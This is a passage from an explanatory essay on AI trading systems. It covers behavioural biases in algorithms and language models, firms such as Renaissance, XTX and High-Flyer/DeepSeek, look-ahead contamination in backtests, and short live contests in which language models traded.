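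### Trading algorithms and the disposition effect

Liaudinskas used the Copenhagen records to test whether trading programs are free of the disposition effect. The exchange labels accounts as human or algorithmic, so he could compare what proportion of their gains and losses the two kinds of trader had realised by the end of the day. Some algorithms trade constantly while many people trade only a few times a month, so his main comparison covers 52 algorithms and 126 human day traders who traded about equally often. The humans realised 22% of their gains but only 14% of their losses. The algorithms realised 32% of their gains and 30% of their losses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

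He then used the weather to test whether psychology was responsible, since a cold trip to work can affect a person's mood and concentration but cannot affect a program. On mornings colder than usual, the gap between gains and losses realised by humans in the first hour of trading widened by 1.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. The effect faded after half past ten. The algorithms did not react to the temperature.

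Programs could still have inherited the bias from the people who wrote them. Liaudinskas thinks the algorithms in his data probably followed fixed rules, so his results mainly show that programmers do not write this bias into their code. In the full data, 25 of 146 algorithms did realise gains faster than losses. They were betting that recent price moves would reverse, and it makes sense to take gains quickly with that strategy. These algorithms made money, whereas humans with the disposition effect did worse than other humans. The same explanation fits the results in an earlier version of the study. *Human vs. Machine* (Liaudinskas, 2022) found the pattern in 11 of the 22 algorithms that traded most often, and all 11 spent most of their time betting on price reversals.

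This is good evidence that programs can avoid an expensive human error, but Liaudinskas did not trace the money that the human day traders lost, so it is not evidence that programs profit from the error. His results also don't cover systems that learn their behaviour from data.

### Biases that language models learn

A system's training data affects which biases it is likely to have. A model trained only on prices learns from the results of human mistakes, but it has no past purchases to regret or reputation to protect. A language model learns from text in which people make, repeat and defend their mistakes. Developers then usually train it further to give answers people rate highly, which could add more human biases.

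In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal biases in people, and repeated each question many times with each model. Six questions test preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten test beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

In the first part of one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. An investor with these preferences will tend to sell winners and gamble by holding losers, which is a common explanation for the disposition effect.

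Larger and newer models had more accurate beliefs but more humanlike preferences. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, but mostly the irrational, human answer to five of the six preference questions. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the human answer to only one preference question, while its successor, Claude 3 Opus, gave it to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that adjusting models to human ratings may be partly responsible. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational.

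A similar split appeared in tasks closer to investing. Shown a random series of numbers, smaller models expected each movement to last longer than it would, as people do, while larger models were more accurate. But when the models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest, the larger ones were more easily swayed by the visually striking parts of a chart, as people are. A language model could therefore forecast prices well and still trade badly on its forecasts.

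All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may answer differently. But one kind of bias became more common as the models improved, so we can't assume that bias disappears in better models.

### Language models in experimental markets

Answers to a questionnaire may not predict how a model trades. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a laboratory market where human traders are known to produce bubbles. Traders can hold cash, which earns 5% interest per round, or an asset that pays an average dividend of 0.7 per round. After 30 rounds they can redeem the asset for 14. The asset is worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend equals the interest on 14 in cash.

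In 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically missed this value by about 21, which is more than the asset was worth. In markets of 20 copies of either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o, it missed by less than 1. Markets of older or weaker models missed by more. GPT-3.5 and xAI's Grok-2 produced bubbles, though much smaller ones than people did.

The models that priced the asset best did not make the most money. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets in which four copies of each of six models traded together. Mistral Large earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o even though prices in its own markets had strayed further from the true value than in any other model's. The best model ended with only 3% more money than the worst, and with only three markets the order may be luck. But if freedom from bias were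 a strong advantage, GPT-4o should have beaten GPT-3.5 easily.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used another laboratory market to test 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and their forecasts determine the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more.

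Suppose five participants keep forecasting 300 and the sixth, who has correctly calculated the asset's true value, forecasts 60. The average forecast is 260 and the price is about 250, so the sixth participant earns nothing. A perfect forecast would be about 286, which is close to everyone else's and would push the price even further from that value.

The more advanced models behaved similarly. Some settled on the true value when trading with copies of themselves, but followed the trend when trading with trend followers. This could earn them higher profits than the simpler models, and could also make prices more volatile. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of participants were models that produce bubbles on their own. Identical groups stayed close to the true value in some runs and had repeated bubbles in others.

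This is the most direct evidence for the second half of Sotala's claim, because some models did profit from the errors of others. However, the others were language models, not people, and the models that profited did so by joining in the error rather than correcting it. This was unusually safe because the game pays for accurate forecasts and never requires anyone to sell. In a real bubble, a trader also has to sell before it bursts.

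### Rationality without better information

How much would a trader earn from perfect rationality alone? Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, study this in a mathematical model. Each human trader receives a private, imperfect signal of what an asset is worth. The AI traders receive no signal and learn by trial and error how much to buy at each price. In the end, each of them buys

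(expected value, given the price − price) ÷ trading cost

which is exactly what a perfectly rational trader with no information of its own would do. Some of the humans, by contrast, have a serious bias. They use their own signals correctly but ignore what the price reveals about everyone else's.

Even these biased humans often earn more than the AI traders. When there is a lot of random trading, the price is a poor guide to the asset's value, so a private signal is worth more. In one illustration, 60% of the traders are human and half of those have the bias. With the volatility of the asset's value set to 1, the biased humans always earn more than the AI traders once the volatility of random trading exceeds 0.3.

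When it is below 0.15, the AI traders win only if the private signals are neither very accurate nor very vague. A human with a very accurate signal doesn't need to learn from the price. If the signals are very vague, human trading puts too little information into the price for the AI to learn anything useful. Humans who are fully rational and have a signal always beat the AI traders. They anticipate what the AI will infer from prices and trade less aggressively, so the AI learns less from them. Because all the AI traders learn the same strategy, each one's profit falls towards zero as their number grows.

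The model doesn't show that AI traders must lose to people, since real systems can read company reports and news as well as prices. But it does suggest that a system that beats people will usually do so because of what it knows or can work out, and only occasionally because they are irrational. Premise 2 therefore gives weak support to the rest of the argument. The ten-person firm would do better to invest in data and forecasting skill than to count on its rivals' biases.

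### Errors that machines add

Machines also make mistakes of their own, such as overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in past data that will not recur. A program that tests thousands of strategies will find many such patterns, and it will lose money by trading on them consistently, even though it has no pride or fear.

Copies of one model also share its mistakes, so having them vote on a trade won't catch an error. Henning and colleagues found that language models' strategies varied less than people's. In the markets with only copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell far below 14, although anyone who bought the asset and held it to the end was certain to get 14 back. Prices never fell that far in the human markets, where a few traders with a different view are enough to start the buying.

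### Taking people out of the decision

If a program makes money because it lacks human biases, its owners have a reason to stop people from interfering with it. A manager who approves the sale of winners at once but asks for more time to think about losers brings back the disposition effect. Approval also takes time, and a short-lived signal may be worthless before anyone has read the proposed trade. Owners who remove the approval step save a salary and get a trader whose decisions don't vary with the weather.

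They also lose the check of a person who makes different mistakes from the program. Liaudinskas (2022) cites research by Simona Abis which found that algorithmic fund managers can learn more than human ones but are less flexible in recessions. A person may notice that a new law or a faulty data feed has made what the program learned from past data irrelevant, while the program goes on trading as before.

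Suppose human reviewers cost the ten-person firm $200,000 a year in salaries and spoiled trades, and the disaster they might prevent would cost $10 million. The reviewers are worth keeping if they prevent such a disaster more than once every 50 years. The owners see the $200,000 in every year's accounts, but they could wait decades to find out how often the reviewers prevent a disaster. After a few good years, the reviewers will look like a waste of money even if they are worth keeping.

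The firm could compromise by letting people shut the program down but not change its individual trades. This keeps most human biases out of daily trading, but someone still has to decide when to shut it down, and the obvious time is after a large loss. Such a loss may mean that the program has stopped working, or that a mispricing has grown, as in De Long and colleagues' model, and the program is about to be proved right. The firm's account shows the same loss in both cases, and the people who must decide which it is are subject to the biases that the program was meant to avoid.

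## Firms that have earned money from machine trading

The ten-person firm is imaginary, but real firms have let programs choose their trades for decades, and a few have become extremely rich. Their programs are narrow AI, so the existence of such firms is enough for premise 1. Premise 3 also requires that some of their profit go to AI research, which has happened much less often.

### Renaissance's Medallion fund

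The Medallion fund has the best published record. Renaissance Technologies, mathematician Jim Simons's firm, has run it since 1988. The fund uses programs to search past prices and trading volumes for patterns, and makes thousands of short-lived bets, some on rising prices and some on falling ones. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. A book review published by the CFA Institute gives averages of 69% before fees and 39% after.

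Renaissance eventually raised its fees to 5% of the money in the fund plus 44% of the profit. If it takes the 5% first, a 66% gain leaves investors with about 34%.

Nobody could have turned $100 invested in Medallion in 1988 into $398.7 million by 2018, a figure repeated in PWL Capital (2020). The calculation ignores fees. After fees, at a steady 39% a year, the $100 would have grown to about $2.7 million. The calculation also assumes that all the gains stayed in the fund, but Renaissance capped Medallion's size, usually reported as about $10 billion, and paid out the rest. At that size, a 66% return brings in $6.6 billion a year before fees, but that income stops growing. Renaissance also closed the fund to outsiders and eventually returned their money, so its own staff now get most of the benefit.

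Renaissance also manages larger funds for outside clients. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) notes that they have done less well than Medallion, and that Simons agreed. In 2016, two of them gained 21.5% and 10.7% after fees, while Medallion gained 25% after much higher fees in a slow year for it. The same firm runs all three, so the gap is probably due more to capacity than to talent.

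In December 2019 the finance professor Bradford Cornell presented Medallion as a counterexample to market efficiency. He compared it with an imaginary investor who always knew in advance when to hold shares and when to hold cash. LeCompte reports in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* that this investor would have earned 39.8% a year, compared with Medallion's 63.3%. (The 63.3% is a compound rate, which is lower than the simple average of 66% because returns varied.) Medallion's returns also tended to move against the market, so they were not a reward for bearing the market's risk. Cornell concluded that nobody had an adequate explanation consistent with rational markets.

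Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, replied that this conclusion reflected Cornell's thinking more than the fund itself. Cornell's evidence does seem to refute the strict view that nobody can have an edge. It is weaker evidence against Grossman and Stiglitz's view, which allows a return to those who pay for research. But in their model, competitors should have driven that return down, and over 31 years they didn't.

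Secrecy probably contributed to Renaissance's success. The firm makes its employees sign legally binding agreements, and its yearly returns became public only in 2019, in Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, thinks people overlook the role of cheap borrowing. He also credits talented staff, better data, a focus on medium-speed trades and the willingness to cap the fund's size.

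Borrowing can make a fund's forecasts look much better than they are, because it magnifies returns. Suppose a fund borrows $5 at 4% interest for every dollar of its own, and its positions earn 12%. It makes 72 cents, pays 20 cents in interest and reports a return of 52%. If the positions lose 12%, it loses 92% of its money. Lenders will therefore lend this much only to a fund whose results are very steady, as Medallion's were. The 66% return greatly overstates what Renaissance earned on each dollar it traded, but the absence of losing years is still hard to explain without a real edge.

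Medallion has gained more from AI research than it has contributed. PWL Capital says the fund took off in 1995, when Robert Mercer and Peter Brown got its share trading to work. They had come from IBM, where they used statistics to make computers recognise speech and translate text. The profits went to Renaissance's staff. Simons gave a great deal to mathematics and science, but the firm is not known to have built a laboratory for general AI.

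### XTX Markets

XTX Markets, which Alex Gerko founded in London in 2015, relies on modern deep learning. XTX says on its website that it forecasts the prices of more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments, trades $250 billion a day and has 300 employees. *How a Moscow-born mathematician turned AI into a money-printing machine* (Kotova, 2026) describes forecasts that look milliseconds to hours ahead.

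XTX uses some of these forecasts for market making, which means offering to buy and sell the same asset at slightly different prices. If it buys at $99.99 from one trader and sells at $100.01 to another, it earns two cents. It can lose money if a better-informed trader sells to it at $99.99 just before the price drops to $99.90. With a good forecast, XTX can lower both prices in time. In other trades, it bets that an unusual price movement will reverse.

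British law requires XTX to file accounts, so outsiders know far more about its income than they did about Medallion's. Chmiel (2026), in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, adds up the accounts of its three main British companies and gets an after-tax profit of £1.71 billion, up from £1.28 billion the year before. The £3.93 billion revenue figure is less reliable, because the largest of the three earns its money by charging other parts of the group for its technology, so the total may count some money twice. But Kotova points out that the British figures leave out the Singapore office, which has had similar revenue in the past.

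The profit is about $2.3 billion. If XTX trades $250 billion on each of 250 days a year, it earns roughly 0.4 cents for every $100 traded, and including Singapore might double that figure. This is Grinold's law on a large scale, because XTX makes a tiny gain on each trade but trades a vast number of times.

XTX Markets' presentation *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026) says that any real edge is usually "tiny and fleeting", and that a powerful model will also confidently learn patterns that are pure noise. Larger models and more data make the firm's prices more accurate, but with diminishing returns. The presentation calls the computing power required "a massive barrier to entry". XTX has an interest in discouraging rivals, but its own spending is consistent with the claim. It has more than 25,000 AI chips and is spending over €1 billion on data centres in Finland.

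XTX pays out most of its profit. The technology company made £1.69 billion in 2025 and paid £1.78 billion in dividends. *XTX Markets' Alex Gerko Earns £682 Million as Profits Jump 54%* (Kirui, 2025) reports that 30 traders shared another £597 million in 2024. The accounts don't show how much money XTX's strategies could absorb, but if XTX could earn the same return on a much larger sum, its owners would have a strong reason to leave more of their profit in the firm.

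XTX Markets pays for AI research, mostly to improve its own trading. It opened a machine-learning unit, XTY Labs, in 2024. The unit's director described its mission as turning AI breakthroughs into "tangible market advantages". XTX has also supported open research, including a $9 million fund for AI in mathematics, but the fund equals only about 0.4% of one year's British profit. The firm has the money and chips to attempt a general AI laboratory, but Gerko, who owns about three-quarters of it, has chosen to build better price forecasters.

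### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded the hedge fund firm High-Flyer in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2015. Baptista reports in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek* that the firm used AI models to build a portfolio of 100 billion yuan, or about $14 billion. It reached that size in 2021. Fortune (2025) cites data showing that at least five of the firm's funds had beaten their benchmarks by more than 20% on average over five years. It also cites an explanation that High-Flyer profited from the impulsive small investors who dominate Chinese markets.

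That explanation comes closer to supporting premise 2 than anything else about these firms. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the profit came from other people's impulsiveness, and the five funds may not be typical of the rest.

High-Flyer began buying AI chips long before it announced a general AI laboratory. Liang told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that the firm went from a single graphics card to 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and then 10,000. He said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do, and that "just a few cards would be enough" for trading alone. That may have been true of the methods High-Flyer used at the time, but XTX's 25,000 chips show that a trading firm can use a large cluster.

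The engineers' account makes the purchase look less like a plan to build a language model. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that they designed the second cluster in 2021 mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They chose a cheaper version of Nvidia's A100 chip and simpler wiring, which gave about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system for about half the price. When large language models arrived, the engineers added faster links between the chips.

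The timing of High-Flyer's purchase mattered more than the price. High-Flyer already owned its cluster of A100 chips when the United States banned their export to China in September 2022. A Chinese laboratory that raised money in 2023 could not simply have ordered the same cluster.

By then its trading business was struggling. In December 2021 High-Flyer apologised for its losses, according to the encyclopedia entry *High Flyer*, and Fortune describes further trouble after regulators tightened the rules for trading firms. The money it managed fell to about $8 billion. In April 2023 the firm announced it would pursue general intelligence, and in May it set up DeepSeek as a separate organisation. Liang told Yu that High-Flyer's research budget was one source of funds, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest because they wanted a quick product and a way to cash out. In their next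 interview, a year later, he said he had no plans to raise money and that the real problem was the ban on advanced chips.

For about three years, the trading firm High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, a general AI laboratory that investors might not have funded on acceptable terms. This is the closest case to the full argument, but outsiders don't know exactly how much High-Flyer spent. At least part of the money also came from clients' fees, unlike the ten-person firm's trading profit.

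High-Flyer stopped taking outside money for its funds a few years ago but continued to earn a large income. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reports that its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025. An outside investor estimated that this could have brought the firm more than $700 million, assuming it charged 1% of the money it managed and 20% of the gains. On 70 billion yuan, the 1% is only about $100 million, so the firm would lose most of this income in a bad year. Not all of the 56.6% came from High-Flyer's trading skill. Its main funds buy shares and don't bet against the market, and similar funds at other Chinese firms returned 35% on average.

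In 2026 DeepSeek turned to outside investors after all. Liang was the largest contributor to the first round (Jiang, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). A second round followed within months, and its largest contributors were the internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the second round, so the last figure below comes from earlier press reports.

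| Date | Spending or funding | Yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First cluster, 1,100 chips | 200 million | Baptista |
| 2021 | Second cluster, about 10,000 chips | 1 billion | Baptista |
| 2023 to early 2026 | High-Flyer's support for DeepSeek | unknown | |
| June 2026 | First outside round | about 50 billion, including 20 billion from Liang | Jiang |
| November 2026 | Second outside round | about 105.5 billion | Yicai Global |

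The two clusters together cost less than 1% of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. Liang's 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) is about 13% of the two rounds and more than four times High-Flyer's estimated 2025 revenue. Much of that money may have come from trading, directly or indirectly, but Jiang does not trace its source.

Premise 3 therefore held for DeepSeek at first, then largely stopped holding. Money from trading paid for chips while they were still available and for the research that made DeepSeek famous. Once the company needed tens of billions of yuan, it had to turn to investors, as its competitors did, though by then it had much more than a trading record to show them.

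DeepSeek's language models did not grow out of the trading programs either. Liang told Yu that they had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer contributed money, computers and some of its engineers, and it could have done the same if it had grown rich in another business. Liang also said that his original team had worked on AI and tried many other fields before it succeeded in finance. He seems to have used trading to fund an interest in AI that he already had.

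### DeepMind's trading project

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was already pursuing general intelligence when it tried to enter finance. In December 2015, a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Demis Hassabis and other DeepMind executives to discuss a joint venture. They later outlined a project called DeepTick to apply AI to trading. DeepMind then continued without BlackRock and assigned more than 20 researchers and engineers to the work.

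The project ended without a product. People familiar with it told journalists in 2025 that the system had sometimes beaten the market in simulations, but that financial markets had proved difficult even for AI. They said Hassabis never made trading a priority and the project faded away. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) says instead that it ended because Google did not approve.

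Both accounts could be true, since Google would have found it easy to refuse a project that Hassabis hardly defended. But they have different implications for premise 5. If Hassabis lost interest, the head of a leading laboratory passed up a possible trading profit because he preferred other research, but if Google refused, the laboratory may have wanted the income and lacked the freedom to pursue it. DeepMind did not need the money to survive in either case, because Google has paid more than $9.6 billion towards its operating expenses.

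It is also unclear whether DeepMind passed up any profit. Its system sometimes beat the market in simulation, but simulations tend to overstate profits, so this is weak evidence that it would have made money in real trading. If DeepMind ever found out what the system would have earned with real money, nobody has said so publicly.

### The firms nobody hears about

DeepMind's project became public years after it ended, and only because journalists were investigating a famous laboratory. A small firm that spent two years on a trading program and then ran out of money would probably have left no public record. This survivorship bias makes the known results look better than they should.

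Suppose 1,000 firms start trading with programs that have no edge, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every year. Those 31 will attract clients and give interviews about their methods, while most of the others close. Anyone who studies only the survivors will conclude that the programs work.

Published rankings have the same weakness. The figures for High-Flyer and its Chinese competitors come from a consultancy that ranks only funds that choose to share their data, and firms with poor results have less reason to do so. Bloomberg notes that fewer funds shared their data in 2025 after regulators tightened disclosure rules.

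Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's returns. A fund with a three-in-four chance of making money each year would do so 31 years in a row only about once in 7,500 attempts, and even then would be very unlikely to average 66% a year. XTX's profits are also hard to attribute to luck, because they come from so many separate trades. These two firms show that a narrow system can earn billions, but not that a new firm with a good model has a reasonable chance of doing the same. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many firms tried.

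Firms also keep some successes secret. Before 2019 few people outside Renaissance knew how well Medallion had done, and smaller firms may be earning a few million a year from programs that nobody has written about. But billions are hard to hide from tax authorities, company registers and lists of rich people, so the successes missing from the record are probably small, though the missing failures could be almost any size below the largest.

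### Whether AI has made it easier to start

JP Morgan Asset Management and Hedgeweek disagree about whether better AI tools help newcomers. In its outlook for the last quarter of 2026, JP Morgan Asset Management wrote that AI-assisted coding, cloud storage and rented computing power had lowered the barriers for new talent. In late November, Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* quoted that view and disputed it. Almost anyone can now build a simple trading model, but Hedgeweek argued that building one was never the real obstacle.

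Data is one of the larger obstacles for newcomers. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion computer-driven share investing business at Jupiter Asset Management, told Hedgeweek that his team had collected data live for 20 years. When the team tests a strategy on the past, it knows which figures were available on each day. A newcomer who buys historical data may get figures that include later corrections, and will then test the program on information no trader had at the time. Jupiter also uses records of its own past trades, which no supplier sells, to estimate the cost of future trades.

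AI tools also seem weak at finding new sources of profit. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, said the text on which language models train contains few if any examples of good research into trading strategies and a huge number of bad ones. That is plausible, since firms keep good strategies secret. Taylor finds the tools most useful for exploring and carrying out experienced researchers' ideas. He also said the tools often suggest changes that greatly improve a strategy in historical tests but add much less in live trading, even when the researchers take strict precautions.

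The people Hedgeweek interviewed work at established firms, which benefit if investors believe that newcomers can't compete. But investors appear to share that view. Xantium, a trading business due to split from the hedge fund firm Tudor in early 2027, is set to start with a record $9 billion and will bring experience from its parent. High-Flyer is a partial counterexample, because Liang and his core team had no background in computer-driven trading and still reached the top of their industry in six years. But they did so in a young market full of impulsive small investors, before many competitors had similar tools.

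The ten-person firm needs less than any of these companies. It can look for opportunities too small to interest XTX and rent computers as required. But it would start with no record of what its own trades cost, and would have to find out by trading with its owners' money.

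## Whether language models can trade at a profit

Renaissance and XTX trained their programs on market data. The ten-person firm could instead rent a general language model without training anything, give it recent prices and news, and ask it what to buy. A language model can already recognize a profit warning or a patent dispute. But it was trained to predict text rather than returns, it may have human biases, and every rival can rent the same model.

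Researchers have tested language models as traders many times since 2025. Developers release new models too quickly for any one model to build up a long trading record first, so each result applies to the models tested and is a poor guide to the limits of newer ones.

### Look-ahead contamination

The easiest way to test a trading program is to replay an old market and count the profit. This is unreliable for language models, because their training data may include what happened next. Suppose a researcher gives a 2026 model the prices and news from January 2021 and asks whether to buy Apple shares. The model answers yes, and the shares rise. It may have weighed the evidence well, or it may have learned from later articles that Apple had a good year. No trader could have profited from those articles in January 2021, because they had not been written yet.

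Look-ahead contamination is a false test result that arises because the model's training data included the test period's outcomes. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *STOCKBENCH* that GPT-5 could accurately describe the trend in Apple's share price in 2021 without searching the web.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much market history a model retains from its training data. (Beta is the part of a return that comes from the market as a whole.) He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69. Kahn rates a correlation of 0.1 as great, so a test on 2022 data could make the model look far better than a great forecaster. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of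 error included zero.

A model doesn't always profit from what it memorized in training. When Wang showed GPT-5.6 Luna the real names of the shares it was trading, its forecasts did not improve. But *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) found a clear effect around company earnings announcements. Given only a share's name and the dates, the same model correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of price reactions before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. A trading agent based on Google's Gemini gained 0.33% per announcement before the cutoff and lost 0.26% after it.

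The size of the error also varies between studies, so researchers can't correct old results by subtracting a standard amount. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), one method of removing what a model recalls cut inflated returns by up to 67%, while another study found only a modest bias in next-day forecasts from news.

Careless timing in a test can give a program future information even if the program remembers nothing. If the test matches news to prices by date, the program can use a headline published at 16:05 to buy at the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company results and bets against it after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when he matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he released each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next market opening.

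To avoid contamination, researchers can test a model only on dates after its training ended, let it trade live, or hide the names and dates.

### Recent and live markets

Chen and colleagues chose recent dates for their simulation, in which 13 models traded 20 large US shares from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 and made daily decisions based on prices, news and company figures. An investor who held equal amounts of all 20 shares would have gained 0.4%. Eight models gained more, led by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 2.5%. GPT-5 gained 0.3%, and the weakest model, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B, lost 2.8%.

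These differences are too small to show skill. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first in a ranking that also took account of risk. It gained 1.9%, but its return typically varied by 1.7 percentage points when Chen and colleagues repeated the test. The simulation also ignored trading costs. In a separate comparison, every model did worse than the passive portfolio while the market fell between January and April 2025, and better while it rose between May and August. GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place in the first period to first place in the second.

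In a live test, a model cannot already know what prices will do, because nobody has written about them yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) let 21 models manage simulated portfolios of US shares and funds at live prices for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every portfolio gained value, with returns ranging from 1.8% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 6.3% for GPT-4.1.

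General ability did not predict these returns. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the returns and scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5, even though it was already an older model at the time. If this also held for later models, the ten-person firm would gain little by waiting for a more capable model, but 50 days of trading are too few to tell.

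Yu and colleagues also checked whether the models were guessing by recalculating each portfolio's return as if its decisions had taken effect several days late. A trader who responds well to today's news should earn less with such a delay. In the share portfolios, a two-day delay barely changed returns, which rose slightly. The models often cited the latest news as a reason for their trades, but acting on it promptly seems to have earned them little.

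The program around a model can matter more than the model itself. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a live test called Agent Market Arena in August and September 2025. They combined four trading programs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and had each combination trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. One program, built to imitate a hedge fund's staff, lost 29.15% on Tesla and gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ether whichever of the five models it used, so changing the model evidently had no effect on its trades.

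Qian and colleagues concluded that language model agents can consistently beat an investor who buys and holds, but their results for Tesla don't support this. Tesla's shares rose 46.9% over the two months, while the best of the 20 combinations gained 40.8%.

### Alpha Arena

Most of these trials used imaginary money, but in Alpha Arena the American research laboratory Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human intervention. The first season ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. The models received market data but no news, and they could borrow enough to hold positions worth 20 times their own money. At that limit, a 5% price move against them wipes out the whole stake.

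Two of the six models in an Alpha Arena trading tournament made money. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the same two winners but puts the four losses between 42% and 59%.

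Trading too often explains part of the losses. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades and spent most of the season out of the market, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and paid fees on each. The households that traded often in Barber and Odean's study followed much the same pattern as Gemini.

A second contest, called season 1.5, ran from 20 November 2025 to early December. Eight models each traded contracts linked to US technology shares under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the $320,000 at stake. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% under rules that let it see its rivals' rankings and 12.1% across all four sets of rules.

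Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that handing money entirely to a language model did not yet work. Sina reports that Flat Circle compared 11 similar competitions and found that the typical model made a profit in only two, which supports his conclusion. This comparison is better evidence than any single model's result, although the contests were short.

### How long a record must be

A trader's average profit has to be large compared with the part of it that luck could explain. Statisticians measure this with the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its margin of error, and usually want a value of at least 2. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the length of the record, so

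t-statistic ≈ yearly information ratio × √years

A trader with an information ratio of 1, which about one professional in ten reaches before expenses, therefore needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. The ten-person firm, with a ratio of 0.5, needs 16 years.

| Length of trial | t-statistic if the ratio is 1 | Ratio needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena's first season) | 0.2 | 9.3 |
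| 50 trading days (Yu and colleagues) | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 82 trading days (Chen and colleagues) | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| One year | 1 | 2 |
| Four years | 2 | 1 |

Even an excellent trader would usually fail to prove their skill in 50 days. If enough traders take part, a bad one can also look good by luck, as with Kahn's 20 worthless strategies. If 21 models had no skill and traded independently, there would be a 38% chance that at least one reached a t-statistic of 2.

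The same caution applies to losses. GPT-5's heavy losses over 17 days don't prove that it traded worse than Qwen3-Max, because both took large risks and Qwen3-Max happened to bet in the right direction. The fees from frequent trading are a more reliable warning, since they cost money whichever way prices move.

### Trading shares without knowing their names

Tests that hide the names of shares can use several years of past data instead of waiting for new data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, had ten models trade shares from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, over data from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. They replaced each company's name with a code and each date with a number. When they asked ten language models to identify the shares and dates, the best model got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time.

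Removing company names changed how the models traded. One model, Step-3.5-Flash, had justified buying an oil company's shares by calling the company a defensive blue chip, although the model had received only prices and trading volumes. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the same numbers with a code in place of the name, it declined to trade in all 25 attempts, so its earlier confidence had come from the name.

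Several models still seemed to do very well. Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85.3%, GPT-5.5 returned 61.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 returned 58.8%, while the index returned 36.9%. Five of the ten models beat the index. The worst, Kimi-K2.6, lost 24.2%.

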